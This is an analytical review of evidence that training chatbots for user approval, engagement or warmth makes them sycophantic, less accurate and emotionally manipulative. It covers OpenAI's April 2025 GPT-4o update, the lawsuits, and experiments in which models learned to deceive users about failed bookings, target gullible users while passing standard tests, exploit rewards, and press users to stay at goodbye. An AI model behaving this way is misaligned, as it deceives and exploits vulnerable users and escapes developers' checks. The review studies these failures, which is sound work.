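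OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It reported no results from versions trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, in which OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

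OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. This behaviour goes well beyond the cheerfulness that won votes on Chatbot Arena. A furious user probably doesn't want a cheerful reply, but may give a thumbs-up to one that expresses the same anger. If so, rewarding a model for approval can make it match whatever the user already feels, which would be harder to notice than a general increase in enthusiasm.

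### Return rates and users in crisis

Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants "healthy engagement" and pays attention to whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come ...". People often do return to a product because it is useful, but HH is a counterexample from OpenAI's own records. Users came back to it more, and the company still decided that it was worse than the version it had replaced.

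The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters describe other conversations in which ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

These cases show that some people had crises while using ChatGPT, but not how common this was or how many of them would have become ill anyway. They also don't show the effect of HH, which was ChatGPT's default for only a few days. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents later sued OpenAI. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), he died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH. His death may be relevant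 to judging GPT-4o as a whole, but this update can't have caused it.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

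The estimates date from after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, so they can't show whether the April update made anything worse. OpenAI also warns that a system that detects something this rare has to tolerate some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, the false alarms would come to 0.05% of users, most of the figure for psychosis and mania. Some users would also have these symptoms whatever chatbot they used, and OpenAI gives no comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

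OpenAI still aimed to increase usage after the rollback. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an announcement to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said OpenAI was facing its strongest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo is evidence that OpenAI had an incentive to make ChatGPT more appealing, but not that it decided to make it more emotional, since a company can also attract users by making its chatbot faster or more accurate.

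### How far the evidence goes

Users' approval influenced the April update twice. Their ratings were part of the reward during training, and their preferences and return rates then helped HH beat the other candidates. The case therefore involves both preference training and engagement optimisation, and is good evidence that the two can select a more emotional model outside the laboratory. OpenAI was choosing between versions of a single model, so the case also avoids a weakness of the Arena data, which mostly compare models from different companies.

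But the versions differed in more than tone, because engineers had also been trying to improve GPT-4o's science, coding and intuition. Users may have returned to HH partly because it was more capable. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the preference for HH or any measurement of HH's tone, so nobody can compare the result with Arena's 64% or with the much smaller effect that remained after adjusting for other features.

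It is also unclear how many people disliked the update. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. OpenAI's emphasis on short-term feedback suggests that flattery that is pleasant in one answer becomes tiresome after a week, which would explain why people approved of HH in testing and objected to it later. The return rates don't fit easily with this explanation, because people who are tired of a chatbot should come back less often, and the users in the A/B test came back more.

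None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI set out to influence people through their emotions. The excess of April 2025 looks like a by-product, but of a kind that people inside the company had anticipated. OpenAI said it wanted a default personality that felt more intuitive and effective, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. The warmth was deliberate, however. Over several years the Model Behavior team had helped turn a prim, robotic chatbot into something closer to an empathetic friend. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

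The case doesn't support firm conclusions about persuasion, because nobody recorded what users believed before and after they talked to HH, or gave a second group the same content in a plainer tone. The accountant and the recruiter heard false claims from a chatbot that also encouraged them, so we can't tell from their stories how much of the effect came from the tone and how much from the claims. How agreement can build into a delusion over a long conversation is a separate question.

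### A cooler model and the users who objected

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post from the month GPT-5 was released, OpenAI reported that the model was also less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Some users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend.

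OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company says this feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

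In April 2025, everybody got the same flattering model, shaped by the combined approval of many users. These settings now let a person who dislikes gushing turn it down. The risk is that the people most drawn to a chatbot's affection are also the most likely to turn it up.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If so, the 0.1% figure understates its appeal. Some of the remaining users were very attached to it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate it for themselves that month.

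### Tests for emotional reliance

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. By this it means signs that someone is becoming attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being.

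The test uses more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad answers. Another AI model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025 passed 50.7% of the time and the version of 3 October passed 97.6%.

Clinicians working with the company found a smaller improvement. They judged 507 responses from conversations about emotional reliance, and the October model gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The two results use different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. But the October model still gave more than half as many undesirable answers as GPT-4o, which is a reason not to read 97.6% as a sign that the problem is nearly solved. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics they assessed.

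A chatbot can pass this test and still be very warm. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good reply, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is glad they enjoy the conversations, and adds that they deserve connection with others too. A model that encouraged this user to give up on people would fail the test, but the test isn't designed to detect whether a warm tone makes users more likely to believe what ChatGPT tells them.

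### The lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November, and Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, so this accusation is broader than the one about HH. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped 12 cases together. The lawyers who requested this argued that ChatGPT's human-like empathy and its tendency to affirm users' emotions were design defects that fostered dependency.

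The group had grown to 33 cases by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, in which case the stricter rules of product liability wouldn't apply. The claims also no longer concern only GPT-4o. One newer plaintiff is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, according to the suit. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT six weeks earlier.

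Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states announced suits on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

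The public record of the April update doesn't establish that claim about intent. The private suits could produce better evidence, because the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to obtain terabytes of internal data. The full A/B results would show how strongly users preferred HH, and the Model Behavior team's messages would show what managers knew about the reasons for that preference when they approved HH.

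## Experiments that train models for approval or warmth

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes, but researchers who train their own models can change one thing and compare the results. In two such experiments, researchers rewarded models for winning the approval of simulated people. In a third, researchers trained models to sound warm and measured how many more mistakes the models made.

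### Rewarding simulated thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. One language model invented users with problems, and another played each user and rated Llama's replies. The researchers then trained Llama to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They repeated this over several rounds, in four kinds of conversation where bad behaviour could get a good rating.

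| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful urge, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice, such as trying smoking | Getting the user to go ahead, because the simulated user then had a good time | To leave out the risks |
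| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned it too. The false booking confirmations count as manipulation because they deceive the user.

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a more realistic mix of users, in which as few as 2% approved of harmful replies and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give harmful replies to the 2% and sensible answers to everyone else. This strategy earns the most reward, since a model that gave everyone the harmful reply would lose the approval of the other 98%.

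The model identified these users from their background. In the main version, each user's description hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the targeting also appeared without these hints, so any detail that separates the two groups may be enough.

The problem is hard to detect when the model targets only some users. When such users made up 2% of those in training, the model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, because these tests don't imitate the users it had learned to exploit.

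The researchers tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

The other remedy used GPT-4o mini to discard conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, so that it never learned from them. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking conversations. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, which was harder for the filter to recognise than a lie. For example, the chatbot asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

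Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often included plans to manipulate them. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who checks it only for hostile intentions could miss the problem.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

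In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who compared two messages at a time, explained their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. The trained models then competed against the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked all the messages for harmful content.

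The paper's summary reports that a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. The gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback, and the two increases come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. The 4.9% gain means that the trained model won 54.9% of its contests against the original, when an equally good model would be expected to win 50%. The table matches each gain with the same model's behaviour.

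| Task, model and training | Contests won | Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| | | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% |
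| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of the percentage increases look large because the starting rates were low. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, while it fell in Llama's posts.

The sales result is especially weak because the whole increase comes from one of the three checks GPT-4o ran on each set of pitches. In the other two checks, it flagged 2.54% of the pitches both before and after training.

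El and Zou also repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by details such as age, education and income. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation didn't change. The increase in populism is therefore the more reliable of the two election results.

These checks mostly measured truth, by comparing each message with its source. El and Zou didn't measure emotional tone or ask anyone what they felt. Their count of populist statements comes closest to measuring tone. In one example, the original model's text called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained models' text described him as resisting "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The new version sounds angrier, but a calm text can also set the people against an enemy, so counting populist statements doesn't measure emotion.

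A post can also become less accurate without becoming noticeably more emotional. For example, one trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing that, according to the article, had killed at least 78 people.

### Simulated audiences and real people

The main objection to both experiments is that language models played the audience, and they may reward things that people wouldn't. *PRISM-X* (2026) supports this objection by comparing real and simulated users in conversations with chatbots. The simulated users were more eager for a relationship than the real ones. They were also more sycophantic than the chatbots, which were in turn more sycophantic than the real users. A simulated audience may therefore overvalue agreement and warmth.

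Williams and colleagues respond that their result doesn't depend on typical users behaving like the simulated ones. Even if only 2% of users would reward harmful replies, a model could learn to identify them. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that a model would learn to do this in a company's training, where ratings are much rarer and noisier than in the simulation.

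El and Zou tested part of their result on people. Participants compared product descriptions from the original Llama with those from the version trained on text feedback, and chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. The simulated customers predicted people's overall preference well, at least for sales. But this doesn't show that people preferred the false claims, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications they can recognise.

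The best evidence from real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model that differed only in how much weight this reward received. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The researchers released each version to randomly chosen users and collected its replies to at least a million prompts.

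| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more "positive and bubbly" and used more exclamation marks. Its replies also scored as more positive in automated sentiment analysis. They stayed almost the same length, so the change wasn't a side effect of writing more. Hearts increased most in emotional conversations, such as role-play, relationship support and companionship.

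The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week. They knew that hearts tended to go to encouraging replies, although they hadn't asked for a bubbly chatbot.

The "bye" figures show the model exploiting its reward. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model started saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply.

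The three versions differed only in the reward, so this is direct evidence that training on real users' approval can make a chatbot's writing more emotional. It fits what happened with the GPT-4o update. But users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% increase is roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The people who use the button also may not be typical.

Han and colleagues didn't test whether the new versions made more false claims or manipulated users. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. This adds some support to the result from Williams and colleagues. Nobody has repeated the experiment on targeting with real users, which would be expensive, and encouraging vulnerable people to take drugs would be unethical.

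### Training models to sound warm

A warm tone might also affect accuracy when nobody is rewarding approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to express more empathy and sound friendlier while keeping the same facts. They then trained GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B to imitate the rewritten replies. Because the models learned from examples, the experiment doesn't test preference training.

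People confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They used 500 questions from each test except the one on conspiracy theories, which has only 125.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, which is a better guide to the usual effect than the increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's summary.

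The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives examples in a summary of the study. Coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm model replied that it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" Asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, a warm model invited the user to dive into an "intriguing piece of history together".

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user mentioned being sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, while admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. Emotional vulnerability therefore seems to matter more than emotion in general.

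All the models also made more mistakes when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models were affected more, making 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

The warm models mostly kept their general abilities. They scored close to the original models on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points.

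To check whether any extra training would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of GPT-4o, Qwen-32B and the larger Llama. They used the same conversations, but rewrote the replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

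### Does warmth have to cost accuracy?

The cold models are good evidence that something about the warm replies caused the errors, but not that every kind of warmth would cause them. Those replies contained validating language as well as friendly words, so a model trained on them might learn to validate what people say, including their mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples from skilled therapists who disagree kindly, which could teach a different habit.

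When the researchers only instructed models to be warm, rather than training them, accuracy also tended to fall, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. They don't claim that every method of making a model warm would have the same effect.

Shi and colleagues go further and argue that much of the damage comes from the training conversations themselves. They trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of each model learned from warm rewrites of ChatGPT's replies and another from the original replies. The original replies often did at least as much damage as the warm ones. For example, training on the original replies lowered Llama's score by 14 points on mathematics and 9 on common misconceptions. Training on the warm replies raised its mathematics score by 2 points and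 also lowered its misconceptions score by 9.

This seems to conflict with the results from the cold models, but model size may explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were all much larger than the models Shi and colleagues used. Warmth training clearly reduced general knowledge only in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had no cold version. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any extra training of this kind, and larger ones mainly when the examples are warm. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations, which may have contributed to the difference.

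Shi and colleagues' results suggest that warmth may still account for some of the damage. They also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, which avoided most of it. But when all the replies were warm, scores still fell by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When the tone suited the task, such as firm for correcting users and warm for emotional support, all three models did better on this test than their uniformly warm versions, and one scored 20 points higher than its original version.

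A model rewarded for empathy became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. This was one training run on one small model, so it shows only that the trade-off can happen when training with a reward as well as when training on examples.

Other models combine empathy with firmness. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compares how sixty language models respond when a user pushes them, including how often they hold firm while empathising. Anthropic's models did so most often, at a rate of 0.77. The company behind a model accounted for 59% of the variation, whereas more capable models were only slightly more likely to respond this way. This suggests that developers' choices matter, though it doesn't show which training methods produced the difference.

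### Softer criticism for upset users

Models not trained for warmth also give less frank answers when given information about how a user feels. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

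In one post, a juror wrote that he had recognised the defendant as someone he had disliked at college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict. When the researchers asked a model to evaluate the juror's actions, its reply described them as highly unethical. When they sent the same post as a message from the user, the reply suggested only that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. Adding that the user had been feeling sad made the reply more sympathetic and less critical.

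Models often criticised the narrator of a post when asked to evaluate them, but withheld that criticism when replying to the user. Claude did this for 27.7% of the posts it had criticised and Llama for 46.3%, with the other models in between. Shifts in the opposite direction were rare. But only the evaluation prompt asked for a judgement. The user's message contained only the post, so some models may have withheld their criticism because nobody had asked for it.

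The effect of emotion is easier to interpret because only the information about the user's mood changed. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. Gemini changed most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Claude changed little when the information came from background instructions, but its rate rose by 16 points when users said they were distressed.

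Li and colleagues also used 400 posts in which people defended unpopular opinions. When models learned that the user was upset, they rarely switched from disagreeing to agreeing. More often they took no position, perhaps by changing the subject or discussing the user's feelings. When the user was angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no position rose by 63.2 points. That figure is based on only about 38 posts, because GPT-4o initially disagreed with few of the opinions.

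Emotion doesn't always make models less honest on questions with a correct answer. Shi and colleagues tested three versions each of two of their small models, adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions. With these remarks, all six versions became more honest under pressure and slightly less sycophantic, but five became worse at medical reasoning. The original Llama's accuracy on medical questions fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

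## Companion apps and chatbots built to form attachments

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai let people talk to an artificial friend or partner. Emotional replies are part of what these companies sell, rather than a by-product of training a model to win approval. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they have a reason to keep people talking.

### How the apps reply to a goodbye

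In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, who teaches at Harvard Business School, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that they chose this moment because a goodbye is a voluntary signal that the user is going, and a company that makes money from engagement will be tempted to act on it. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

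The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six popular apps. The users were simulated, although the paper's summary describes the 1,200 goodbyes as "real farewells". GPT-4o exchanged four messages with each companion, and then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The audit therefore shows how the apps respond to new users.

Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six kinds, with some replies fitting more than one. The chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon in about 34% of these replies, suggested that it would suffer in 21%, and pressed the user for an answer in 20%. It offered something to stay for, such as a selfie, in 16%, described holding the user back in 13%, and ignored the goodbye in 3%.

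An earlier version of the paper put the overall rate of manipulative replies at 43%. The later version gives 37.4%, or 374 of 1,000 replies from five apps. That figure excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the rate to 31%. The phrase "nearly half" still appears in the later version's closing discussion, though it fits the older figure better.

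The rate varied widely between apps, from 59% for PolyBuzz and 57% for Talkie to 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The result for Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a declared social purpose), suggests that companies can avoid these replies.

The audit can't show what causes the replies. De Freitas and colleagues list training, developers' instructions and unplanned side effects as possibilities. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to popular characters picked at random, so a possessive reply may simply have been in character.

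### What keeps people from leaving

In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to an AI companion named Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100.

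| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

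The paper's best-known result, a 14-fold increase in engagement, comes from the second row. The reply added 3.37 messages, more than 14 times the neutral group's average of 0.23. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone in the neutral group wrote again. In absolute terms, people stayed for about 80 extra seconds.

The most effective reply offered information and was one of the least emotional, while the plea "I need you!" had the smallest effect of the five. The neutral reply wished people a calm and peaceful day, which closes the conversation. No group received an unemotional reason to stay, such as an offer to save the chat, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from emotion.

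After the conversation, people rated how angry, curious or guilty they had felt and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then estimated how much of each reply's effect each feeling explained. For all five manipulative replies, anger helped explain why people wrote more, but not why they stayed longer. Some of these people were telling the chatbot off. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while guilt and expected enjoyment did not help explain the effect of any reply.

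But curiosity seems to be only a small part of the explanation. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, it accounted for 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages, compared with the 3.37 that the same reply added in the first experiment. Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote again after a manipulative reply. One person told the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough." About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

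The follow-up also found that "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so people don't need to be attached to a chatbot for this reply to delay them.

The pleading and restraining replies did the most damage to the imaginary app, making readers much more likely to say that they would quit, warn other people about the app and hold the company liable. The offer of "one more thing" had no significant effect on any of these. De Freitas said in an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they noticed something, though not enough to make them want to leave. According to a newer summary of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they suspect manipulation.

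None of the experiments included a direct question about trust, and the people who rated the imaginary app had never used it. Someone who has chosen a clingy character may mind less when it begs them to stay.

### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

The goodbye experiments cover a few minutes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of a warm chatbot over four weeks. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

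They changed the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes. To make one, they collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking answer with a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose:

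steered activity = original activity + λ × vector

The researchers used five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A higher λ made the model more likely to joke, express emotion, claim to have experiences and show an interest in the user. A lower λ made it colder and more formal. Written instructions could have produced similar differences, but users can get a chatbot to drop them. When simulated users asked the steered model for a different manner, its manner barely changed.

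The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five versions to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered more questions a month later.

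At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest from people coming to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. People found both kinds equally helpful throughout. The most appealing version was moderately relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5).

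Over the same month, people in every group grew sadder when each week's conversations ended, but their sadness rose about 1.2 points a week faster at λ = 1 than at λ = −1. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions were also more likely, by 5.8 points, to say they would seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

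Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, where people want something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants fitted the pattern. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person developed it. When the relationship-seeking versions were used for personal conversations and the relationship-avoiding ones for policy, there was one additional person for every 11.

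Not every measure of attachment grew. Sadness increased mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so some of them may have been reacting to the end of the study. The feeling that the chatbot understood them declined in every group, and faster with the warmer versions. At the end, 44% of people chose to give up some of their time to say goodbye to the chatbot, but the relationship-seeking versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones.

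The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. After a month, the warm versions had made no measurable difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social lives.

These results suggest that companies may overvalue warmth when they collect preferences, because raters usually judge a chatbot after a single exchange, when warmth has its biggest advantage. The results also suggest how users could have returned more often to the flattering GPT-4o update while others complained about it, since how much people want to use a chatbot can differ from how much they like it. The trial can't test that explanation, because the researchers paid people to come back every day.

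Commercial models may already be close to the most appealing level of relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score answers from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28.

### OpenAI and MIT's study of ChatGPT

An earlier trial found less evidence that an engaging manner makes people dependent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for 28 days through text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic.

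After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, the engaging-voice and neutral-voice groups were both slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than the text group. The engaging voice was no worse than the neutral one on these measures. But it led people to use ChatGPT for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time could hide part of the engaging voice's effect.

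A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that software detected emotional cues more often in text replies than in replies from the engaging voice, so text was not an unemotional baseline either. The trial therefore compares different ways of using ChatGPT more than high and low levels of emotion, which may be why its results differ from those of Kirk and colleagues.

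In the study's best-known finding, heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable with other people. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much time people spent using ChatGPT. Long conversations may make people lonelier, or people who are having a bad month may talk to ChatGPT more. The second explanation is less likely because the researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but they couldn't adjust for everything that happened in people's lives during the month.

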